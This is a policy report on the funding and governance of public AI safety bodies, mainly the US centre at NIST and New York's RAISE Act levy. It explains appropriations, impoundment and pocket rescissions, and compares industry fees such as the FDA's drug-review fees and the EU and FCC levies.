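# Designing AI safety funding that survives hostile changes in government

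## How public AI safety work is paid for

Public AI safety work is what governments do to find out how dangerous advanced AI systems are and to limit the harm. It means testing models, writing standards, collecting incident reports and responding when a system causes damage. Governments began to set up specialist bodies for this work in 2023. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In this report, "the US centre" refers to the body under any of these names.

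Most public money for AI safety comes from annual budgets, which a new government can quickly cut, freeze or redirect. Here, a *hostile government* means one that wants to end, shrink or redirect a programme its predecessors set up. The term is neutral, since voters may have elected that government to do this, and the programme may deserve it. Legislatures have found many ways to shield money from their successors, including industry levies, trust funds, endowments, independent boards and laws that are hard to repeal. Most of these remove a step in the ordinary budget process or make that step harder to interfere with, so this section describes the ordinary process first.

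### What the money buys

The US centre, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no power to compel anyone. It says its job is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's list of the centre's recent work includes draft guidance on evaluating "uplift" (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and practices for handling incidents that happen while developers train or evaluate a model.

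Incident reporting is less developed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a planned clearing house to which banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks, so that the others could patch the same weakness. The institute expects a minimally funded US centre to have little part in setting up the clearing house.

The same think tank estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the centre. A minimal version, with basic evaluations and baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. Doing everything would cost $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running the evaluations and monitoring the field. The estimate allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, all costs included, and adds only 10%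 for contracts and grants and 8% for computing, so about 85% of the money goes to staff and overhead. At that rate, the $10 million that Congress has been giving the centre pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. A few months of uncertainty can damage such a programme, even if it isn't abolished, by leading staff to take other jobs.

### The route of one dollar

Take a dollar in the centre's budget for fiscal 2026, the US government's financial year from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

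The standard funding process starts with *authorisation*, a law that sets up a programme and permits Congress to fund it, often with a suggested amount, but doesn't itself provide money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, although the centre had no authorising law of its own. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte thought this figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

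NIST then submits its budget request to the Commerce Department, the department submits its own to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and the president sends the result to Congress. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the institute spends one year's money while Congress debates the next year's and NIST staff draft the request for the year after that. The request does not bind Congress. For fiscal 2026, the president proposed cuts of 24% to 57% for the science agencies in the appropriations bill that funds NIST, and Congress refused most of them (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*).

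An *appropriation* is permission to spend. Congress grants it through twelve annual bills, and NIST's money is in the one for Commerce, Justice and Science. An *annual appropriation* lapses unless Congress renews it. For example, the draft for next year from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) provides sums "for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027". Congress can also make money available for longer. The same draft lets the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, keep $102 million of its $590 million for a further year.

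The 2026 bill became law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That was almost four months into the fiscal year it funded, and after a record-long government shutdown. When Congress misses the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels for weeks or months. If Congress doesn't pass one, most of the affected work stops.

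The law gives NIST large sums under broad headings, and the two chambers' appropriators publish the detail in an accompanying explanatory statement. For 2026, as Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the US centre. The $55 million was a minimum and the $10 million a maximum, so an administration could have met both terms by giving the centre $3 million and spending the other $52 million on AI work elsewhere in NIST. Other rules would make that harder. The 2026 law directs agencies to follow the statement, and they need the appropriations committees' approval before *reprogramming*, which means moving money from one listed purpose to another.

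The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then has to release the money through *apportionment*, a step that gets little public attention. OMB divides each appropriation into portions, usually by quarter or by project, and may attach conditions. An official who commits more than OMB has apportioned violates the federal Antideficiency Act. Agencies must also send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of enactment, and NIST's calendar includes an executive branch review of that plan. The deadline for the 2026 appropriation was 9 March, with less than seven months of the fiscal year left. If the executive branch refuses to release money that Congress has appropriated, or delays it, that is called *impoundment*.

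*Obligation* is when the government binds itself to pay, by signing a contract, awarding a grant or having an employee work a day. One-year money that has not been obligated by 30 September cannot be used for new commitments. *Payment* comes last, sometimes years later, when the Treasury sends the cash. Obligation provides most of the protection, because a government that wants to get out of a signed contract has to cancel it and may have to pay compensation. If the money has not been obligated, the government can let it expire.

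### Money that needs a yearly vote and money that does not

Some spending does not go through this annual cycle. A *permanent appropriation* is permission to spend that continues until a law ends it. Social Security pensions and interest on the national debt are funded this way. American budget documents usually call such spending "mandatory" and the annual kind "discretionary". *Advance appropriations* fall between the two, because Congress approves them in one year for use in later years. The Commerce, Justice and Science agencies had $1.391 billion in advance appropriations for fiscal 2026, from two laws that an earlier Congress had passed.

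Two procedures can take money back. A *rescission* is a law that cancels an appropriation before the agency has obligated it. It can also catch money that an agency obligated and then freed again, for instance by cancelling a contract, so cancelling contracts and rescinding funds work well together. *Reconciliation* is a special budget procedure that lets the Senate change taxes and permanent spending by simple majority. An ordinary bill, annual appropriations included, in practice needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. (NIST's slides also use the word "reconciliation", but there it only means settling the differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill.)

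Annual and permanent funding are vulnerable in different ways, and it is not obvious which is safer. Annual funding needs Congress to act every year, so opponents can do a lot of harm by stalling. Permanent funding continues through a deadlock, but a party that holds the presidency, the House and 51 Senate seats can remove it without any votes from the other party.

### The US centre's budget so far

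The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress puts the centre's budget at $15 million, which is also correct because it includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The fund lent the centre $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. If the centre used the loan on schedule, its funding fell by a third on 1 October 2026 without anyone voting for a cut.

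The administration has asked for much more in fiscal 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee paper for a July 2026 hearing, gives the request for the centre as $27 million, while slides by Gates and Szakal of NIST give $28 million. The difference is probably a routine adjustment of $0.947 million, which is part of the $17.0 million the request adds for AI at NIST. The slides seem to count that whole increase as the centre's. Both sources start from a 2026 base of about $11 million, slightly above the "up to" $10 million in the explanatory statement, and neither gives a reason.

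| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre | up to 10 | 27 or 28 |
| All NIST work on AI | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| NIST total, without projects that members of Congress chose | 1,183.9 | 854.0 |

The last two rows also matter for the centre, because it works with the rest of NIST on its guidelines. Two-thirds of the institute's 53.8% headline cut comes from removing one-off projects. Without those projects, the cut is about 28%, which is still severe.

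Congress has not settled on an amount. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported on 15 May would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, a little less than the president requested and, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million less than in 2026. Gates and Szakal list no House amount for the centre. If the centre grows under that bill, some other part of the laboratory budget will have to shrink.

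The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* on 12 November. The statement supports AI research in general terms. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, finds that the Senate bills would keep most civilian research funding close to 2026 levels. The group adds that the drafts tighten reporting rules, partly because agencies had delayed, redirected or not spent money Congress gave them.

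By early December 2026 neither version was law. At the start of September, Congress had passed a stopgap funding bill (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), which runs out on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected another one lasting into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap keeps agencies' funding at existing levels unless Congress writes in an exception, so the centre entered fiscal 2027 on roughly its 2026 amount, about six months after the president had asked to more than double it.

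### When money counts as having survived

A budget line can survive a change of government and still achieve nothing, so its size is a poor measure of success. A funding safeguard works only if the money arrives on time and someone competent spends it on its original purpose.

The US centre's fiscal 2026 money passes the first part, at least in that Congress appropriated it. It does badly on the second, since the full-year figure came sixteen weeks late.

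A change in the centre's purpose is harder to judge. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations" had been disguised as national security. The 2027 request still includes money for tests of vulnerabilities and national security threats, but it also sets aside $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Someone who thinks the founders of 2023 wanted a safety body will call this redirection. But no statute fixed the centre's purpose, and the 2026 explanatory statement asks only that it advance AI "research, standards, and testing", which covers both the old programme and the new one. If this does count as redirection, a government can fit the definition of hostile while asking for more money.

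Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He proposed recruiting them for "tours of duty", short spells in government. The centre has also lost leaders and publications, and a larger appropriation would not by itself bring them back.

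## How a hostile government stops or redirects money

A hostile government has roughly eight ways to stop or redirect a programme's money. Routes 1 to 3 go through Congress, and the executive can attempt the others alone. Later sections refer to the routes by number.

1. *Propose a cut.* The president asks Congress for less money, or none, in the annual budget request. Congress can stop the cut by ignoring the request. The Trump administration tried to end two education programmes for migrant students, and Congress funded them anyway. The administration then tried to cancel $24.9 million of that money through route 4, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026).

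2. *Let authority lapse.* Annual appropriations and many programmes end on a set date, so a hostile government only has to prevent renewal. Congress can stop this only by passing a new law, which usually takes 60 Senate votes and the president's signature. The US centre's technology loan, for instance, needed no vote to end.

3. *Rescind by law.* Congress passes a rescission. If the president proposes it under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the Senate limits debate and a simple majority is enough. Either chamber can stop it by not passing the bill. In 2025 Trump proposed to cancel $9.4 billion and Congress agreed to $9 billion. No president had got a bill through this procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

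4. *Impound.* The 1974 Act lets the executive do this temporarily and on conditions, and the executive claims more. Courts can order the money released, and so can Congress by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, can report violations and sue. In GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025), its lawyers found that the agency that funds museums and libraries had illegally withheld grants. The agency had not answered their questions, so they relied on sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data.

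5. *Cancel grants and contracts.* This reaches money the government has already obligated, usually through termination clauses in the award. Recipients can sue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, cancelled more than 1,800 grants, according to The Washington Times (2025), and GAO found that this broke the 1974 Act. The Supreme Court nonetheless let nearly $800 million of NIH cuts proceed while the lawsuits continued. Other recipients have done better: in September 2026 judges ruled against the administration over cancelled teacher-training grants, as Lieberman (2026), in *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*, reported. The administration also cancelled climate grants whose money had already left the Treasury.

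6. *Remove staff.* The executive manages the federal workforce and can lay people off, or leave posts empty. Courts sometimes intervene. The Commerce Department's website has carried notice of a court order delaying layoffs at the Census Bureau, the patent office and an agency for minority-owned businesses. GAO is less help here, since it found no violation of the 1974 Act when the Department of Homeland Security cut staff at three of its own oversight offices.

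7. *Replace leaders.* The president or a department head appoints someone who will run the programme differently, or run it down. The Senate can reject nominees for posts that need its confirmation, and some statutes limit dismissals, although a 2026 ruling on dismissing agency heads affects how much those limits are worth. A new head can also turn money away, as the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did by refusing to request its funding.

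8. *Keep the money and change the purpose.* Appropriations often describe their purposes broadly, which leaves the executive room to choose. Congress can narrow the wording, and courts can step in if the spending falls outside it. In July 2026 two senior Democratic appropriators accused the Energy Department of planning to use carbon-capture money to support coal plants, according to the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy.

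### The 1974 Act and its 45-day clock

In the early 1970s President Nixon withheld large amounts of money that Congress had appropriated, and states, organisations and individuals filed more than 60 lawsuits. Courts consistently rejected his claim that the Constitution let him do it. These court losses helped persuade him to stop, and Congress then passed the Impoundment Control Act.

The Act covers two kinds of withholding. A *deferral* delays spending. The president may defer money only to provide for contingencies, to make savings or where another law allows it, and the delay may not run past the end of the fiscal year. In a *rescission proposal*, the president asks Congress to cancel the money, and a policy disagreement is reason enough. The president sends Congress a "special message" listing the amounts, and OMB can hold them back for 45 days while Congress decides. Unless Congress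 passes a bill in that time to cancel it, the money "shall be made available for obligation".

The 45-day count excludes any adjournment of more than three days by either chamber, but Congress now usually holds token sessions during its breaks, so in practice every calendar day counts. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the president sends a message on or after 16 August, the 45 days therefore run to the end of the fiscal year or beyond, and one-year money expires on 30 September. Withholding money until it expires in this way is called a *pocket rescission*, and it gives the president the cut even if Congress never votes.

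### Is a pocket rescission legal?

The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to GAO on Rescissions* (2018), by its general counsel, Mark Paoletta, sets out the executive's case. Paoletta argues that the Act gives the president 45 days and sets no limit on how late in the year they may start. Congress wrote a year-end limit for deferrals in the next section of the Act, so leaving one out for rescissions looks deliberate. He also cites precedents under President Ford in 1975 and President Carter in 1977, when money lapsed during the waiting period and GAO recorded this without objecting. In 1975, GAO told Congress that the waiting period was "a major deficiency" in the Act and asked for an amendment to stop funds lapsing.

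GAO's request for an amendment counts against its current view, because an office that thought the Act already banned the practice would have had less reason to ask for one. In *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025), GAO replies that its position has evolved with later Supreme Court decisions and changes to the Act. It now reads "shall be made available for obligation" as a command with one exception, a rescission bill passed by Congress. Agencies can't obligate money after it expires, so on this reading the executive must release it while there is still time to spend it sensibly. GAO also argues from the Constitution that the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act of 1996 because it let presidents cancel parts of enacted laws on their own, and it thinks a pocket rescission does much the same.

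The precedents are weaker than they look. Ford sent his message 67 days before the money expired, and Carter sent his 73 days before. Without the long August adjournments of those years, both waiting periods would have ended in early September, weeks before the money expired. The sums were also small, about $10 million and $21 million, and Congress later passed a bill approving Carter's cut. The argument from the text is stronger, and the legal publication Lawfare calls it plausible.

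Russell Vought, the White House budget director, makes the bolder claim that presidents have a power to impound money that doesn't depend on the Act. In January 2025 he said that "200 years of presidents have used this authority." Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee reply that the Supreme Court, the Justice Department's own legal office and GAO have all rejected such an inherent power.

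### August 2025: $4.9 billion and the question of who may sue

Aid organisations had been suing since February 2025 over the administration's freeze on foreign aid. On 28 August an appeals court threw out part of an order protecting the money. Within hours, and 33 days before the fiscal year ended, the president sent Congress a special message proposing to cancel $4.9 billion across 15 accounts. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), the Senate did not receive the message until 8 September, so the waiting period ran to 23 October, into the next fiscal year.

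On 3 September, District Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to obligate about $10.5 billion in expiring aid, including $4 billion that the message covered. He appeared to read the Act as giving the president no power to withhold money while Congress considers a proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither GAO nor OMB reads it that way.

On 26 September, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order covering the $4 billion. The majority found the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the 1974 Act blocks the organisations' lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. It also said the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the organisations. The majority called its view preliminary and did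 not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. She pointed out that under the Act's opening section, nothing in the Act affects the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She added that the government had told the appeals court a month earlier that private groups could bring such suits. The decision's practical effect was permanent because the money was due to expire four days later.

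If the preliminary view becomes settled law, most organisations that lose money through impoundment will be unable to enforce the spending laws themselves and will depend on the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to sue.

### September 2026: the same tactic at home

On 25 September 2026 the president tried again to cancel funding, this time $810 million from 11 domestic accounts. Five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was away until after the November election. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that most of the money was for programmes serving refugees and unaccompanied migrant children. The foreign affairs argument from 2025 does not apply to these programmes, but it is still unclear who may sue.

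GAO responded four days later, concluding in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority Congress has already enacted". Vought dismissed this as the work of a "hyper partisan" office, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). GAO's decisions don't fit that description very well. Of ten listed on its *Impoundment Control Act* page, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed. In early October, GAO found that the White House had illegally withheld more than $1 billion from education and health research.

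GAO had still not sued by then. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, attributed this to GAO having only an acting comptroller general, who is wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. The president has a role in choosing the permanent comptroller general, and fedbudgetguy cites a report that the White House was considering Vought's deputy. The Act also requires the comptroller general to wait 25 days after reporting a violation before suing. GAO's letter was dated 29 September, so GAO could not have sued until late October, more than three weeks after the money expired.

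Recipients were quicker, and housing groups sued before the deadline. Judge Jia Cobb then delayed the expiry of $56 million in housing counselling grants. A group of states also sued, relying on the Constitution and the appropriations laws as well as the 1974 Act. Cobb's order suggests that a fast lawsuit can keep money available, but the Supreme Court could still decide that these plaintiffs had no right to sue.

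Congress could close the gap. A bill from Representative Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires. In January 2026, however, the Senate rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions. Congress did put dozens of spending controls into that winter's funding law, and an OMB spokeswoman responded that they had compromised "none of our executive authorities".

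For AI safety work, the risk depends on how Congress words the appropriation and what the money buys. Suppose a testing body has a one-year appropriation of $10 million and spends 85% of it on staff and overhead, roughly the share in the Institute for Progress estimate. The body obligates most of that $8.5 million as people work, so a pocket rescission on 28 August would withhold only about $0.8 million of it. The rescission would also withhold the money for every contract the body had not yet signed, so an outside laboratory waiting for a September contract could lose the contract's full value.

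Money that Congress makes available "until expended" never expires, so a president can't withhold it until it lapses. He also can't withhold money that a statute requires an agency to pay out, such as grants that a formula divides among the states. But when money without an expiry date sits unspent for years, a later Congress has more to rescind through route 3.

### The US centre: same money, different job

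As far as the public record shows, nobody impounded or rescinded the US centre's money in 2025 or 2026, and Congress did not cut its appropriation, but the centre's work and the people in charge of it did change. The centre gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Under President Biden, leading AI companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre and follow the government's guidelines on testing and transparency. When the Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from the name in 2025, it kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also made the centre industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to represent the US abroad against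 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last job is close to the opposite of what many people expect from a safety institute. The 2026 renaming probably matters less, since it followed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported.

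In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who was out within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

On 2 June the president signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The centre was not among the three bodies in charge. By the end of that month, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its own test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible", and praised the centre's public work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing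 Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help an attacker. NIST still lists new draft guidance from the centre, so the halt seems to cover test results more than standards. But outsiders need test results to judge whether a particular model is dangerous and how well the centre tests for danger.

The latest change is the hardest to confirm. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that AI companies dislike. Nobody has produced an example, but one would be hard to find because the results are unpublished.

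Other people think the arrangement could help the centre, because being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. The administration has asked for a much bigger budget for the centre in fiscal 2027, but it did so months before the reported arrangement, so the arrangement can't have caused the request. Being close to the White House can get the centre a bigger budget request, but Congress decides whether to fund it.

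Most of the legal protections against impoundment don't help here, because GAO has no withheld money to report and no grant recipient has lost an award to sue over. The terms Congress attached to the money don't help either, since tests still count as testing if the results are unpublished. The centre's appropriation is unchanged, so checking it would not reveal that the centre's duties have changed and its test results are no longer public.

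## Levies and fees on AI developers

From 1 January 2027, New York will bill the largest AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. This is a *levy*, a compulsory payment by an industry to cover the cost of overseeing it or repairing harm it causes. A levy weakens the common argument that cutting an office saves taxpayers money, because the industry pays for the office.

The levy is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

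Designers of a levy must decide who pays, on what *base* (revenue, computing power or number of models, for example), at what rate, who collects the money and who may spend it. In New York, "large frontier developers" pay. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, collects the money. It also supports a new AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

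Under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the department adds up the cost of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs", and charges the developers "in pro rata shares" rather than at a fixed rate. No large developer may build, release or run a frontier model in New York without paying. If a developer pays late, the office can hold a hearing and impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which seems to mean that late payers owe double.

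No developer has paid the levy yet. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, New York's AI oversight office, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the office had opened registration for developers by mid-November. The White House opposes state AI laws like New York's, so a federal override could also end the levy.

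### What each developer would pay

The Act leaves open what the shares are proportional to. Revenue is the simplest choice, and the formula is then:

developer's payment = cost of the office × (developer's revenue ÷ revenue of all developers that pay)

Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and three developers, A, B and C, have revenues of $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. Together they earn $50 billion, so each pays 0.04% of its revenue. The table shows their bills in this case and three others.

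| Millions of dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pay by revenue | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| C leaves | 13.3 | 6.7 | – |
| A leaves | – | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| All three pay, with half the cost split equally | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

When A leaves, the other two pay two and a half times as much and the office still gets its $20 million. If the law had instead fixed the rate at 0.04%, the office would collect $8 million, 60% less. Setting the levy to cover the office's cost protects its budget much better, though it makes each developer partly responsible for the others' shares.

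A would be unlikely to leave New York to avoid paying $12 million, because the Act covers any model that runs even partly in the state and A would have to give up its customers there. A would more likely refuse to pay and sue. The office would then lack most of its income until a court ruled, unless the department could collect A's share from B and C in the meantime.

The department already has a formula like this for cryptocurrency firms, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. It classes each firm as small, medium or large twice, once by the value of the currency it holds for customers and once by its number of transactions. It assigns 10% of its supervision hours to the small firms, 30% to the medium ones and 60% to the large ones, and the firms in each class share the cost of those hours. With one firm in each class, the split matches the 2, 6 and 12 in the first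 row of the table. The department divides its remaining costs equally among all firms, as in the last row, where C's bill more than doubles. Firms get four estimated bills a year and a fifth that corrects for what the department actually spent, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023).

The department started licensing crypto firms in 2015, but the law let it charge only banks and insurers until the legislature changed that in 2022. The formula for the crypto levy followed in April 2023, eight years after licensing began. New York's AI law avoids this delay because the Act included the charge from the start.

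Basing the fee on revenue is a harder problem for AI than for crypto because some frontier developers belong to companies that make most of their money from other businesses. The $500 million threshold counts affiliates' revenue. If the department also counted it when setting the shares, and a fourth developer joined whose parent earns $350 billion, mostly from advertising, that developer would pay $17.5 million of the $20 million. A's bill would drop to $1.5 million.

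A levy based on computing power would probably track the danger of a model better than one based on advertising sales, but the department would have to rely on figures from the developers. Charging per model would be easy to administer but also easy to avoid, since a developer could release one large model instead of five separate ones.

### Who may spend the money

DIGIT still depends on the state budget despite the levy, because New York's constitution forbids paying money out of state funds without an appropriation. The office began as a proposal in the governor's fiscal 2027 budget, according to the department head's testimony to legislators (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). If a hostile legislature appropriated less, the office would spend less and developers would be billed less. A hostile governor could get the same result by leaving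 posts empty, and developers would have little reason to object because they would save money.

The levy also pays only for "administering the obligations" in the Act. The office receives incident reports and summaries of developers' own risk assessments, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report. Under the New York State Senate text, it has no duty to test models. The state would probably need a new law before it could charge developers for a testing team like the US centre's. It is unclear whether the levy covers the attorney general's new AI unit, which will enforce the Act from outside the department.

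### Drug-review fees and the funding floor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. For fiscal 2025, a company paid $4.3 million to have an application with clinical data reviewed, plus an annual fee of just over $400,000 (RAPS, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*). In return, the FDA agreed to meet performance goals and maintain its staffing (Brossi, Werner and Reynolds 2026, *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms*). Drug fees now pay for about 70% of drug review. Fees on all the products the FDA regulates brought in $3.3 billion of its $6.9 billion budget in 2024.

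Reviews have become much faster. BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* reports that David Beier, an investor, put the average at two and a half years before the fees and ten months in 2025. *PDUFA*, from the biotechnology industry's association, BIO, gives similar figures. Beier and BIO both have an interest in keeping the fees, but the change is too large to be a matter of presentation. It is harder to tell how much of it came from the money and how much from the deadlines, because Congress introduced both together.

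The fees still depend on Congress, which has to renew the fee law every five years. The current law expires in September 2027. Each year's appropriations act also has to let the FDA collect and spend the fees, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. A hostile government can therefore use route 2 against the fees and let them lapse.

Congress also worried that later Congresses might treat the fees as a reason to stop funding the FDA, so it added a *funding floor*, a condition that fee money can't replace a minimum level of ordinary public funding. According to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), Congress has to keep its own contribution above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, or the FDA has to return the fees. The FDA also has to spend a minimum amount of its ordinary funding on reviews.

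The spending condition became a problem in April 2025, when the Trump administration began to lay off about 3,500 FDA staff. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA’s user fee programs*, warned that the agency might spend too little of its ordinary budget to meet the condition and that the fee programmes could collapse within months. The fees for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, looked most exposed. If the agency missed the spending minimum for those fees, it would have to return money it had already spent, and its officials could face fines or jail, according to Pink Sheet's *Missing BsUFA Revenue Trigger Could Open US FDA Staff To Criminal Penalty*.

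The layoffs also reached staff who ran the fee system. Fifteen of them had been preparing the next round of talks with industry, according to a Reuters report cited in Fierce Pharma's *RFK Jr.'s FDA staff cuts claimed key user fee negotiators*. Others calculated each year's fees. In Axios's *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025), one former official said, "I don't know how they'll set the fees for next year."

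The collapse did not happen, at least for prescription drugs. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary told senators that the cuts were mainly administrative and that the agency would meet its review targets. The agency sent out its fee invoices for fiscal 2027 on 18 August 2026, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fees also seem to have protected reviewers, because Gibson Dunn's *FDA's User Fee Programs at a Crossroads* found that the layoffs had not targeted them. Work that fees did not cover was more exposed to cuts. When the House proposed its fiscal 2026 budget for the FDA, agency staff feared that they would have to cut other programmes to keep spending on reviews above the floor.

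I would be wary of copying this floor for AI. If the government cuts its own share below the floor, it also loses the fees, which deters a government that wants quick drug reviews. But a government that wants to close an AI testing body would welcome this rule, because a modest cut to the public money would also cut off the developers' fees. A safer rule would hold the fees in reserve until the public money returned, so that nobody could destroy the whole budget by cutting part of it.

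### Two levies that went to court

The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the services according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing and the others cover its share. That cap would be a poor fit for AI developers, which can have billions in revenue and still lose money.

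Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions because the Commission had written its method for counting users into the decisions it sent to individual companies. The Act required it to set the method in a *delegated act*, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member governments can block. The companies got no immediate refund, because the court left the bills in force for up to twelve months to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

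New York could face a similar problem, since the RAISE Act doesn't define "pro rata". If the department set the formula through its invoices instead of a formal regulation, a developer would have an obvious ground to sue.

The American case is about how much a legislature may leave to an agency. A 1996 law makes telephone companies pay into a fund that extends affordable service to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or cap. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, using forecasts from the non-profit company that runs the fund. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

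In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the law lets the FCC raise only what is "sufficient" for the purposes Congress described, and that the non-profit's role was acceptable because the FCC has the final say. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, objected to a tax with no rate and no ceiling. A federal AI levy that covered only the cost of a named office would probably be easier to defend in court than the telephone levy, because an office's running costs are easier to check than what counts as sufficient phone service.

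The revenue subject to the telephone levy has been shrinking, a problem the Court did not have to solve. The levy's rate rose from about 6% of the companies' interstate and international revenue in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025, largely because customers moved from phone calls to internet services that don't pay in. The revenue subject to an AI levy on chatbot subscriptions could shrink in the same way if developers started bundling their models into other products.

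### Does paying for oversight buy influence?

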